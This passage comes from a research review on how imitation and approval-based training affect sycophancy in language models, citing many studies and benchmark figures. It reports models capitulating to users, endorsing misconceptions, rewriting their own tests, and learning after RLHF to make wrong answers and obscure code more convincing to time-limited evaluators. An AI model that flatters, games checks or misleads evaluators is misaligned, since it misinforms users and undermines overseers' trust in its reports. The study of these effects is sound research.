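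*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) argues that, in general, what models learn through reinforcement learning carries over to new rules, while what they learn through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does not. One of its tests is a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The models still needed some SFT before reinforcement learning to learn the output format.

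Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) repeated the card game in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* and saved checkpoints throughout SFT. A Llama model's success rate with the changed rules peaked at 17.5% early in SFT, then fell to 9.0% as SFT continued. Reinforcement learning brought it back to 15.4%. A Qwen model followed the same pattern with smaller changes and recovered almost completely. In this game, much of the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning came from repairing damage from too much SFT, and a developer could have done as well or better by stopping SFT sooner.

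Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) counts a problem as within a model's reach if any of many attempts succeeds. By this measure, reinforcement learning did not extend the base model's reach, but copying a stronger teacher did. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) adds that copying has this effect only if the student learns new knowledge from its teacher. When a small model copied only a style of reasoning, its accuracy on a maths benchmark rose from 60% to 68%, but it could not solve a wider range of problems.

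Later work is more favourable to reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can extend what a model can do. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that demonstrations can determine whether reinforcement learning has this effect. After seeing examples of two-step problems, a model learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems of three to five steps. Without those examples it made no progress, although it could already do each step separately.

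These results suggest that imitation is the better choice while the demonstrator knows much more than the model, but loses its advantage as the model catches up. That supports the claim that demonstrators set a ceiling. But the rewards that took Nvidia's model past R1 depended on correct answers, so its gains don't show that a developer needs human approval.

### Imitators that beat their demonstrators

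Imitation also doesn't always limit a model to the skill of the people it copies, because it usually copies many people at once. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small models on records of human chess games and gave them no reward for winning. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, and another only games by players rated up to 1300. Both played at about 1500 when they almost always chose the move they rated most likely.

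The improvement comes from picking the most likely move, which works like a vote among the players. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the rest split evenly among six different mistakes. Each mistake then gets only 10%, so a model that picks the most likely move always finds the best one. In the chess games, this raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions.

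Sampling at temperature 1 removes the advantage. The model then plays like a player picked at random from its training data, so its average result equals the average across those players, which can't exceed the best player's. Zhang and colleagues prove this for the case where all the demonstrators face the same situations and contribute equally.

Voting also works only if the players make different mistakes. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did no better than those players, probably because stronger players' moves vary less. If 45% of players make the same mistake and only 40% find the best move, the model will make that mistake every time. Agreeing with a confident user may be a shared mistake of this kind, as in the earlier example where always choosing the most likely answer turned a 60% habit into a certainty. Zhang and colleagues say that their result is about removing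 errors and is not evidence that an imitator can find solutions beyond any human expert.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two other ways a model can outperform the people it imitates. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on text by simulated experts about a fictional world, so they knew exactly which facts each expert had right. Voting worked here as well. With 100 experts who each knew a fifth of the facts and made independent mistakes, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly.

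The second way is for each expert to write mostly about what they know. Take a lawyer and a cryptographer who are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, and suppose each wrote 80% of the training text on their own field. If the questions are evenly divided, each expert is right 60% of the time. A model that copies the mixture exactly is right 78% of the time (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%), even at temperature 1. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a copy can only beat both if:

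> average of (r_a − r_b) · (g_a − g_b) > 0

Here r_a and r_b are how well each expert does on a topic, and g_a and g_b are their shares of the text about it. The better expert must therefore tend to write more of that text. The third way is to combine facts that no single expert has all of, such as where a person works and which city that employer is in.

All three can make an assistant more knowledgeable than any contractor who trained it, without any ratings, but they depend on having many demonstrators who differ in useful ways. They help much less with a task that all the demonstrators find too hard.

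### Copying a person who has AI help

Another reply is to improve the demonstrator. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano suggests that an AI could imitate a person who already has help from a simpler AI. Repeating this process is called iterated amplification. Experts first show how they split a hard question into easier ones and combine the answers, and a model learns to copy each step. In the amplification step, many copies of the model work on a question together. A new model then learns to imitate the group's output, and the cycle repeats.

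The method is called imitative amplification if the new model learns by imitation, and approval-based amplification if the model learns to produce answers that the amplified group rates highly. AI safety researchers William Saunders and Evan Hubinger disagreed about whether the difference is fundamental.

Saunders (posting as William_S, 2019) argued in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* that the imitation and approval versions of iterated amplification can perform the same tasks in much the same way. Imitation trains the model directly on the answer that the amplified group would rate highest, while approval finds that answer by trial and error. With unlimited computing power, both reach it. In practice, Saunders expected imitation to learn faster from good human examples and to bring fewer surprises, and approval to work better when the examples were poor or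 hard to copy.

Hubinger thought that both of Saunders's schemes were approval-based, since someone has to search for the highest-rated answer before the model can imitate it. Pure imitation differs from these schemes in the same way that plain SFT differs from SFT on top-rated answers. Hubinger argued for pure imitation on the grounds that people know what a perfect version of it would be, a huge tree of people asking one another questions. A perfect version of approval-based amplification would have models between those people, each optimizing for the approval of the people below it. He argued that this second tree isn't safe if people's approval can be gamed. He also doubted that raters could fix the problem by scoring how close the model's answer was to their own, because seeing the model's answer might change what they thought.

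Saunders replied that the people in the tree could run the same search themselves. Unless their instructions forbid it, a person might search every possible answer for the one that others would rate highest, and a faithful imitator would copy the result. Forbidding the search might make the system less capable. But he agreed that imitation was more likely to be safe for problems that people could break down without such a search, and he wanted to use imitation as far as possible and approval only when necessary.

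By the end they disagreed less about safety than about how many problems imitation could solve. Hubinger thought that a tree of carefully instructed people was more likely to be uncompetitive than unsafe. Christiano also worried about the block-stacking problem. Once the amplified group is much more capable than the model that has to copy it, the model's closest copy may be a bad one. One proposed remedy is for the group to simplify its demonstrations, as a teacher does for a child.

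OpenAI had tried iterated amplification only on toy algorithmic problems when it introduced the method in *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*. The argument shows how imitation might exceed human ability without seeking approval, but it is weak evidence that imitation can do so on real tasks.

### Rewards that need no rater

Verifiable rewards have the stronger record, since Nvidia's model outperformed its teacher after training with them. This doesn't show how they affect sycophancy, because a model can carry habits from one kind of task to another.

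The main limitation is coverage. *SARL* (2026) describes a "bottleneck of verifiability": the method relies on tasks with an objectively right answer, and many domains have none. Developers have extended it to more tasks. Bercovich and colleagues wrote prompts containing up to ten detailed instructions and used an automatic checker to reward the model for obeying them, which covers part of what makes an assistant useful. They still used RLHF for general helpfulness and conversation. They also found that training a model to follow instructions exactly could make it worse at conversation, and that training it for conversation could make it worse at following instructions.

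Some "verifiable" rewards still involve judgement. A science answer may be a paragraph of explanation, which simple matching can't mark. Hu and colleagues used a language model to decide whether each answer meant the same as the reference, and Bercovich and colleagues did the same with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Such a judge has less freedom than a rater choosing the better of two essays, because it compares each answer with a fixed reference. But a wrong answer that the judge accepts still earns the full reward, so some incentive to please an evaluator remains.

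A program can be fooled too. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, models rewrote their own tests. Sagtani and Garg caught a simpler flaw before training. The task descriptions in an early version of their benchmark leaked the answers, so a crude keyword method got a perfect score. After they fixed the leak, the same method scored 0.296.

An accurate check of the final answer may still reward bad reasoning. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the usual objective reinforces any reasoning that ends in a correct answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that models whose reward levelled off quickly tended to give correct answers that their reasoning did not justify. These models had memorised answers rather than learned a method. A user who relies on such a model's explanation could be misled even though nobody trained the model to please anyone.

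### Which tasks still need human approval

The case for returning to human approval is weak for maths, much of programming and factual questions with known answers. Demonstrations can teach the basics, and automatic checks can then improve the model further. The false belief in the running example falls into this group, because a developer who knows the truth can reward the model for correcting it without asking whether anyone liked the correction.

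Ordinary advice and conversation have no such check, but competent people can demonstrate them. A developer could train on those demonstrations and accept an assistant that users like less. Results from InstructGPT and Llama-Nemotron suggest that users would in fact like it less. It is harder to say how much of that drop would reflect a loss of usefulness, because usefulness is usually measured by what people prefer.

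The pressure to use approval is strongest when developers want open-ended work, such as a summary or a research plan, done better than any available demonstrator can do it. No program can fully score such work, and averaging many demonstrators helps only if their faults differ. If people can recognise a better result, their judgement is valuable, and developers can combine a limited amount of it with demonstrations. But Swamy and colleagues' argument depends on judging being easier than doing. A rater with an hour to assess research plans that would take months to test can't be sure which is better, and may reward the one that sounds more convincing.

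## When models begin to agree with users: evidence from successive training stages

Developers sometimes save a copy of a model, called a checkpoint, after each training stage. If a model learns to agree with users from raters' approval, the checkpoint from just before approval-based training should agree much less than the one from just after. If it learns the habit from the text and demonstrations it copies, the earlier checkpoint should already have it. Researchers have made this comparison since 2022, and in 2026 several teams made it on models whose developers publish a checkpoint from every stage. Their results conflict, partly because they measured different things.

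### The early conflict

In 2022, Perez and colleagues tested Anthropic's models with an imaginary user who gives a short biography, states an opinion on politics, philosophy or language research, and asks the model to choose between two answers. Large models usually chose the answer that matched the user's view, about as often before RLHF as after many steps of it. The researchers suspected that the models learned this from their training text, since people on sites such as Reddit often talk to others who share their views.

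Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) ran the same tests on Google's PaLM models in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. Agreement with users rose by 19.8% between the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter base models, and by another 10% at 540 billion. Instruction tuning, which here meant SFT without raters, raised it again, by 26% on average for the smallest model. The researchers suggest that the tuning data did not teach the models to tell a user's opinions from their instructions.

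The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist found a different pattern in OpenAI's models in *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023). The base models agreed with users at close to the 50% rate expected by chance. Davinci sided with the user 53.7% of the time, and an OpenAI researcher reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. But text-davinci-002 nearly always agreed, even though OpenAI had trained it with FeedME, the filtered form of SFT, rather than reinforcement learning. An earlier FeedME model, text-davinci-001, agreed much less. The training procedure therefore can't explain the difference between those two models, which more likely came from a change in the data.

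Readers suggested that the gap between OpenAI's base models and Anthropic's might exist because the two analyses used different statistics or ended their prompts differently. nostalgebraist tried changing both, and neither change made much difference.

Sharma and colleagues tracked sycophancy in Claude 2 during its reinforcement learning. The model was already sycophantic at the start, and it became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. They concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute to sycophancy too, but that a reward model that strongly discouraged it should have trained it out.

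They then used the same reward model for best-of-N selection, which means sampling N answers and keeping the one that scores highest. With up to 32 samples from an earlier Claude model, this made the poem mistakes less common. The same reward model had thus pushed one habit in opposite directions. Shapira and colleagues derive a formula for best-of-N that suggests how this could happen:

> change in the average of g = N · Cov( g, U^(N−1) )

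Here g is 1 if an answer repeats the mistake and 0 otherwise, and U is the share of the model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher than that answer. Selection therefore depends only on how answers to the same prompt rank against each other. But reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so a habit rewarded on other prompts can spread to questions about poems. The two experiments also started from different models, which alone may explain the difference.

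### Three open model families

Yang and colleagues made the most direct test of whether preference training is to blame. They ran three benchmarks on each main checkpoint of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. In their version of SycEval, the user objects to a correct answer with four rebuttals of increasing force, ending with a citation. The opinion test is the one by Perez and colleagues, and the ELEPHANT score averages four of that benchmark's measures. All figures are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic:

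| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
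| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training was DPO for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and a related method, APO, for SmolLM3. It raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average, and three of those rows are for OLMo 3. In every row, the SFT checkpoint's score was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

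ELEPHANT provides the strongest evidence that sycophancy increases mainly during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT raised sycophancy scores by 27 to 35 points, and preference training then changed them by at most 4 points. Most of the increase was in validating users and avoiding direct advice. Accepting the user's premise was already common in the base models, as it is among people.

The 92% figure is less impressive on the opinion test, because a model with no leaning would score 50. Measured from 50, the SFT version of OLMo 3 had only about two-thirds of the final model's leaning (29.6 points out of 43.5). The SFT version took the other side in 20.4% of its answers and the final model in only 6.5%, which is a large loss for a user who wants to hear a contrary view.

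Most of that loss came after preference training. OLMo 3's last stage, reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, raised its agreement with opinions by 11.7 points, the largest rise after SFT in the table. Such rewards don't directly depend on whether raters like agreement. Reinforcement learning may have made an existing tendency to agree more consistent, much as always choosing the likelier answer does, but Yang and colleagues did not test this. The same kind of stage raised Tülu 3's agreement by only 1.5 points.

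They also scored the training data against each model's internal direction for sycophancy. The average SFT example scored about as high as the average preference example in SmolLM3, higher in Tülu 3 and lower in OLMo 3. But there were about 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples for SmolLM3, 17 times as many for OLMo 3 and 7 times as many for Tülu 3. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT datasets.

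Counting examples may understate what preference training does, because DPO learns from the difference between the preferred and the rejected answer. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones, so preference training pushed the models towards the sycophantic direction, even though benchmark scores often stayed flat or fell.

### Deference to a claim and capitulation under objection

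A user can put pressure on a model by stating a belief in the question, or by objecting after the model has answered. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that models begin to give in to these two kinds of pressure at different stages of training. They tested 13 checkpoints from the Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

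Their main idea is that a model changes its answer only if the pressure outweighs its confidence. They read the probability that the model gives to each option, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and compute two quantities:

> lead = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer), without the suggestion
>
> push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

The answer can switch to the suggested option only if the push is at least as large as the lead, with both measured in log-odds. On a question with two options, a base model that gives its own answer a 70% probability has a lead of 0.85, so a push of 1 changes its answer. An assistant that gives its answer a 98% probability has a lead of 3.9, so a push of 2 lowers the probability to 87% without changing the answer. A test that counts changed answers would rate the assistant as less sycophantic, even though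 the user moved it twice as far.

Something similar happened in the real models. Training after the base stage made the typical lead 2 to 20 times larger, with little change in accuracy on most of the question sets. When the prompt contained a false suggestion, the later checkpoints changed their answers less often than their base models did, even though the suggestion pushed them at least as much.

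Every base model already gave more weight to some speakers than to others. A professor's claim influenced the models' answers more than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time", and a user who insisted had more influence than one who said the answer "might be" B. Yao and colleagues chose ten such comparisons, and in 196 of 200 cases the difference went in the same direction in the base model and the released model trained from it. They infer that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining.

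The tendency to agree with users comes from pretraining, but later training strengthened it in three of the five model families. Merely mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") makes a model more likely to choose it, so the effect of the user's opinion was measured against that baseline. In the base models, the opinion added about one unit of log-odds to the baseline. In the released OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models, it added between two and four units, while in the Llama family the effect hardly changed.

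The pattern was different when the user objected to an answer by saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or an alternative. The base models abandoned 20% or fewer of their correct answers at every level of confidence, except for Qwen's least confident answers. The released models abandoned more than half of their correct answers on the fifth of questions where they were least confident, and between 6% and 52% on the fifth where they were most confident.

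After SFT, the models already abandoned correct answers to agree with users. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint did this most often, and DPO reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose from SFT to DPO and again in the final model. A model can therefore learn this habit from demonstrations alone, and preference training can then strengthen or weaken it.

Objections changed far more answers when they named an alternative. "I think the answer is B" changed 12–52% of the later checkpoints' correct answers when it came before the question, and 61–100% when it came as a reply. High confidence did little to prevent these changes in most of the checkpoints, and every OLMo 2 checkpoint after the base changed all of its most confident answers. But Qwen 2.5's released model kept about three-quarters of its most confident answers, so assistant training doesn't inevitably produce this behavior.

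*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding about claims in the prompt. The study tested models with seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion, irrelevant facts and a false earlier answer from the assistant. The Llama 3.1 base model switched from a right answer to the one the cue pointed to on 11 questions, and its assistant version did so on about 5,950. Three other families showed a similar gap. Qwen 2.5 was the exception, and its base model switched more often than its assistant. This may be because Qwen's developers had used earlier assistant models to filter the pretraining text and write some of it.

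These figures are counts, and they include only questions the model answers correctly without the cue. A base model that performed poorly on long prompts written for assistants would have answered few questions correctly, leaving few answers for the cue to change. That might explain why Yao and colleagues, who used shorter prompts, found that base models changed their answers more often than assistants did.

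The models' internal activations make the two studies' findings easier to reconcile. Gupta and colleagues tried to predict from a base model's activations on which questions its assistant version would give in to a cue. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their predictions scored 0.70 for a user's explicit suggestion, against 0.54 on the same questions without the suggestion. Scores for the other cues they compared averaged 0.54 and 0.52. Base models' activations thus clearly reflect a user's suggestion but hardly reflect the other cues.

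### How much a model yields, and on which questions

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints of 30 open models, 504 of them from pretraining. They gave the models short first-person stories and asked whether the narrator had acted wrongly. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend who is allergic to nuts. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, trying both "wrong" and "acceptable", and then had the user disagree, agree or make a neutral remark.

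The neutral remark is a useful control, because models sometimes change their verdict for no reason. Near the end of its first stage of pretraining, OLMo 3 abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time after a remark that expressed no opinion. Huang and Cai therefore measured capitulation as the extra chance of a change when the user disagreed:

> capitulation = P(verdict changes after disagreement) − P(verdict changes after a neutral remark)

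Most of the models capitulated before SFT or preference training. When this began seemed to depend on the training data. OLMo 3's capitulation score rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, when its developers added text containing instructions and answers to the last part of pretraining. Apertus's score stayed low until SFT, which raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. K2-Horizon capitulated from its earliest public checkpoint.

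Together, the training stages after the base model changed the score by a median of 0.11, raising it in some model families and lowering it in others. The developers of OLMo 3 trained one version of the same base to answer directly and another to reason at length first. The direct version capitulated less than the base, while the reasoning version capitulated more.

The average shows little about which questions a model gives way on. Huang and Cai recorded how far each model moved under pressure on each of 240 stories, then tested how much an earlier checkpoint improved predictions of the released model's pattern over those based on its behaviour without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, predicting from the checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting from another company's assistant, trained from the same base model, removed only 19%. In the OLMo 3 and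 Tülu 3 families, checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations removed between 39% and 89%, so demonstrations set part of the pattern and preference training set most of the rest.

Preference training may therefore greatly change which questions a model gives way on, even if the average stays flat. Hermes 3 and Meta's own assistant both began as Llama 3.1 8B, but on the peanut story, a disagreeing user raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3 and only from 49% to 60% in Meta's assistant.

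The researchers suggested both correct and incorrect verdicts to the model, so some of the changes they counted were corrections. Their score measures how easily a user changes the model's answer, which is sycophancy only when the user is wrong.

### A preference stage that more than doubled agreement

The best evidence against preference training comes from Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked OLMo 3 a thousand factual multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly, then objected in 11 different ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The SFT checkpoint switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time. The rate rose to 32% after DPO and stayed about the same during reinforcement learning.

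The cause was how the preference pairs were built, not raters who liked agreement. For about half of OLMo 3's pairs, nobody compared the answers. The developers had a large model, Qwen3-32B, write the preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, write the rejected one, assuming that the large model's answer would be better. When users object, the large model also changes its correct answers 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. When Blank and colleagues trained a student model on these pairs alone, the rate at which it changed correct answers reached 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

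The DPO formula shows why. If model C writes every preferred answer and model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is the log of the ratio between their probabilities. Putting it into the solution for RLHF gives:

> π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · ( p_C(y | x) / p_R(y | x) )^(1/β)

Suppose teacher C agrees with a false belief 30% of the time and teacher R does so 10% of the time. A student that imitates C settles at 30%. With β = 1, DPO multiplies the student's odds of agreeing by the ratio of the teachers' odds, about 3.9, so a student that starts at 30% rises to 62%, about twice C's rate. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students with different pairs of teachers, and the log of the ratio between the teachers' rates predicted the students' rates well (R² = 0.76).

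Fine-tuning OLMo 3 on the preferred answers alone, with ordinary SFT, increased agreement by less than half as much as DPO did. Six other methods that contrast good and bad answers all increased it at least as much as DPO. These results directly support the view that imitation is safer, since the same answers did much less harm as demonstrations than as the preferred answers in a comparison, though they still did some.

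The training data show little sign of rewarding sycophancy. Only 4% of the pairs come from conversations of more than one turn, and just 11 pairs contain a factual correction by the user. In none of those 11 does the model wrongly give way. A model acting as judge found agreement slightly less often in the preferred answers (5.9%) than in the rejected ones (6.4%). When only one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, it was preferred in just 10.6% of cases. By the test that Shapira and colleagues propose, such data should have reduced sycophancy. But their theorem treats each prompt separately, whereas training a real network on one kind of prompt also affects how it answers others.

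Blank and colleagues also could not remove the effect by filtering out the worst examples. They dropped up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs, choosing those that pointed most strongly towards the unwanted behaviour, and the model gave in to users nearly as often. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a similar attempt with another detector, in which removing 30,000 pairs helped only slightly. The tendency seems to be spread thinly across the dataset, so a developer who checks demonstrations or comparisons one at a time would probably miss it.

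### Why the measurements disagree

Yang and colleagues tested the same OLMo 3 checkpoints as Blank and colleagues, but DPO raised the SycEval score by only 3.3 points in Yang's test and the agreement rate by 20 points in Blank's. A ceiling effect doesn't explain the gap, because the odds of giving way also rose much less on SycEval (by a factor of about 1.15) than in Blank's test (about 3.4). SycEval uses open answers to maths and medical questions, and its rebuttals escalate to justifications and citations, whereas Blank and colleagues asked for a bare answer and then objected once without an argument. DPO may have made OLMo 3 much more sensitive to plain disagreement while barely changing how it reacts to apparent evidence.

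SycEval probably inflates some base models' scores because it has no neutral second turn as a control. A base model that changes its answer for no reason can look sycophantic. OLMo 3's base model had the highest SycEval score in the table, 78.4%, and Huang and Cai found that an earlier OLMo 3 checkpoint often changed its verdict without any pressure. The fall in SycEval scores at SFT may therefore show that models became steadier rather than more independent.

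"Base" also means different things for different models. OLMo 3's pretraining ends with instructions and answers, which are effectively demonstrations. SmolLM3 has a similar stage between its base model and SFT. Its SycEval score was 65.9% for the base model, 24.5% after the intermediate stage, and 53.4% after SFT. SFT therefore seems to have reduced sycophancy if the comparison starts from the base model, but it more than doubled the score of the checkpoint just before it.

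Results from similar tests usually agree. For Tülu 3, three teams found that DPO made the model slightly better at keeping a correct answer when a user objected. DPO also increased the model's tendency to echo a user's opinions by 7.2 points. For the OLMo family, the same three teams found that DPO made the models capitulate more, though by very different amounts. The effect of preference training on sycophancy depends on how the developers made the preference data and on what the user does.

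### Whose demonstrations and whose approval

None of the 2026 studies compares training on human demonstrations with training on human approval. Preference-trained frontier models wrote much of the SFT data in the open recipes, so a high sycophancy score after SFT may come from those models' approval-based training. Yang and colleagues show that a student model can become sycophantic without any preference training of its own, but they don't show that imitating people would have the same effect.

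In OLMo 3's preference data, a rule labelled some pairs according to which model wrote each answer. GPT-4.1 judged the answers in nearly all the other pairs, which came from a pool of 23 open models. A similar automatic judge chose the preferred answers for Tülu 3. The small or negative effects of preference training in these models are therefore weak evidence of what happens when people do the rating, and the large effect in OLMo 3 came from the pairs labelled by the rule. A judge such as GPT-4.1 may have inherited human tastes from its training, but it may also be stricter about facts than a hurried person.

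The most detailed evidence on human approval itself is still from Sharma and colleagues. They took 15,000 comparisons from the part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer. GPT-4 described each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model used those features to predict the crowdworkers' choices and was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

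Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a win. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also helped. But by the covariance argument, even a small preference for agreement can make it much more common under strong optimisation if nothing else in the reward counters it.

The researchers also tested a harder case, where the flattering answer is well argued. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write persuasive answers endorsing them, keeping the best of 4,096 attempts. Claude 2's reward model, which Anthropic had trained on a mixture of human and AI judgements, scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if it explained the mistake, but for the most believable misconceptions it still scored the false answer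 above such a correction 45% of the time.

Human raters, working without internet access, made the same comparison between the persuasive falsehood and the explained correction. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became more believable. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves and had no pride at stake, so many of their errors must have come from failing to see which answer was true.

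The selection experiment shows the effect of such errors. For the hardest misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues sampled 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic and used the reward model to select the best. About 75% of the selected answers still endorsed the misconception, compared with about 25% under a perfect judge of truth, so the reward model often failed to select a truthful answer when one was available.

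The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the clearest case of approval from real users increasing sycophancy at a known point in training. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* adds that approval influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had asked its testers to look at tone and style, but not specifically at sycophancy. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users in a trial had rated it well, and OpenAI launched it.

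## Whether approval-based training teaches models to mislead their evaluators

RLHF may make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people judging them. This is a stronger worry than a model agreeing with a user's politics, which need not mislead anyone who scores its answers. Testing it requires tasks where researchers know the right answer but the judges lack the time to work it out. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test, which used reading comprehension and programming.

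### Evaluators with a time limit

The reading questions come from the QuALITY dataset, and each concerns a passage of about 5,000 tokens. The model chooses between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argues for its choice. The programming problems come from the APPS benchmark. For each, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average).

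Wen and colleagues started with two models trained to imitate. For reading, they fine-tuned the base model Llama-2-7B on 531 answers and arguments from an earlier study of debate, and for programming, DeepSeek-Coder-7B on 2,148 reference programs. They then applied reinforcement learning. One reward model for the reading task was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on votes in Chatbot Arena. The programming reward used no human ratings and checked whether a program passed the two easiest unit tests. Wen and colleagues chose it because people in a pilot study had judged programs by writing two or three simple tests.

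People then judged the answers without knowing which version of the model had written them. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could refer to the passage. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Before → after reinforcement learning | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
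|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The last row covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions the model failed. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions and spent slightly longer on the later programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds versus 540).

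The imitators' bad arguments were often easy to spot. One argument began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. After reinforcement learning, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence more plausible. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. In one case, the program written after reinforcement learning passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the imitator's program, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

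Wen and colleagues also trained versions with a reward for actual correctness. Accuracy rose, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. The harm therefore seems to come from what the reward fails to measure rather than from reinforcement learning in general. Removing human raters isn't enough to prevent it, because in the programming experiment a weak automatic check also led to programs that misled people.

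The study compares imitation with imitation followed by reinforcement learning. Evaluators accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong answers from models trained only by imitation, even though those models had not been rewarded for being convincing. Reinforcement learning raised that rate by 18 to 24 percentage points. But the study had no comparison model that kept training on demonstrations during the reinforcement learning stage, so it can't show what more imitation would have done. The demonstrations for the reading task may also have taught some persuasion, since they came from debates, where people write to win over a judge.

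### Passages that the model never received

Wen and colleagues presented their result as a product of ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disagreed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During reinforcement learning, the software had cut each reading passage to about 480 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage. Because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't identify it, training could mainly improve how convincing the argument sounded.

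When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The imitation-trained model it started from already picked B 88.5% of the time. They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, which can take longer inputs, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had left accuracy at about 50%.

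They also went back to the shortened passages while keeping the newer model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the fall in the original experiment depended on more than the missing text.

The re-examination by Chandna and colleagues covers only the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward, and they did not repeat the human evaluation. A model that is right 72% of the time could still make its remaining errors more convincing than before. In the programming task, the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Nobody has rerun that experiment without these limits.

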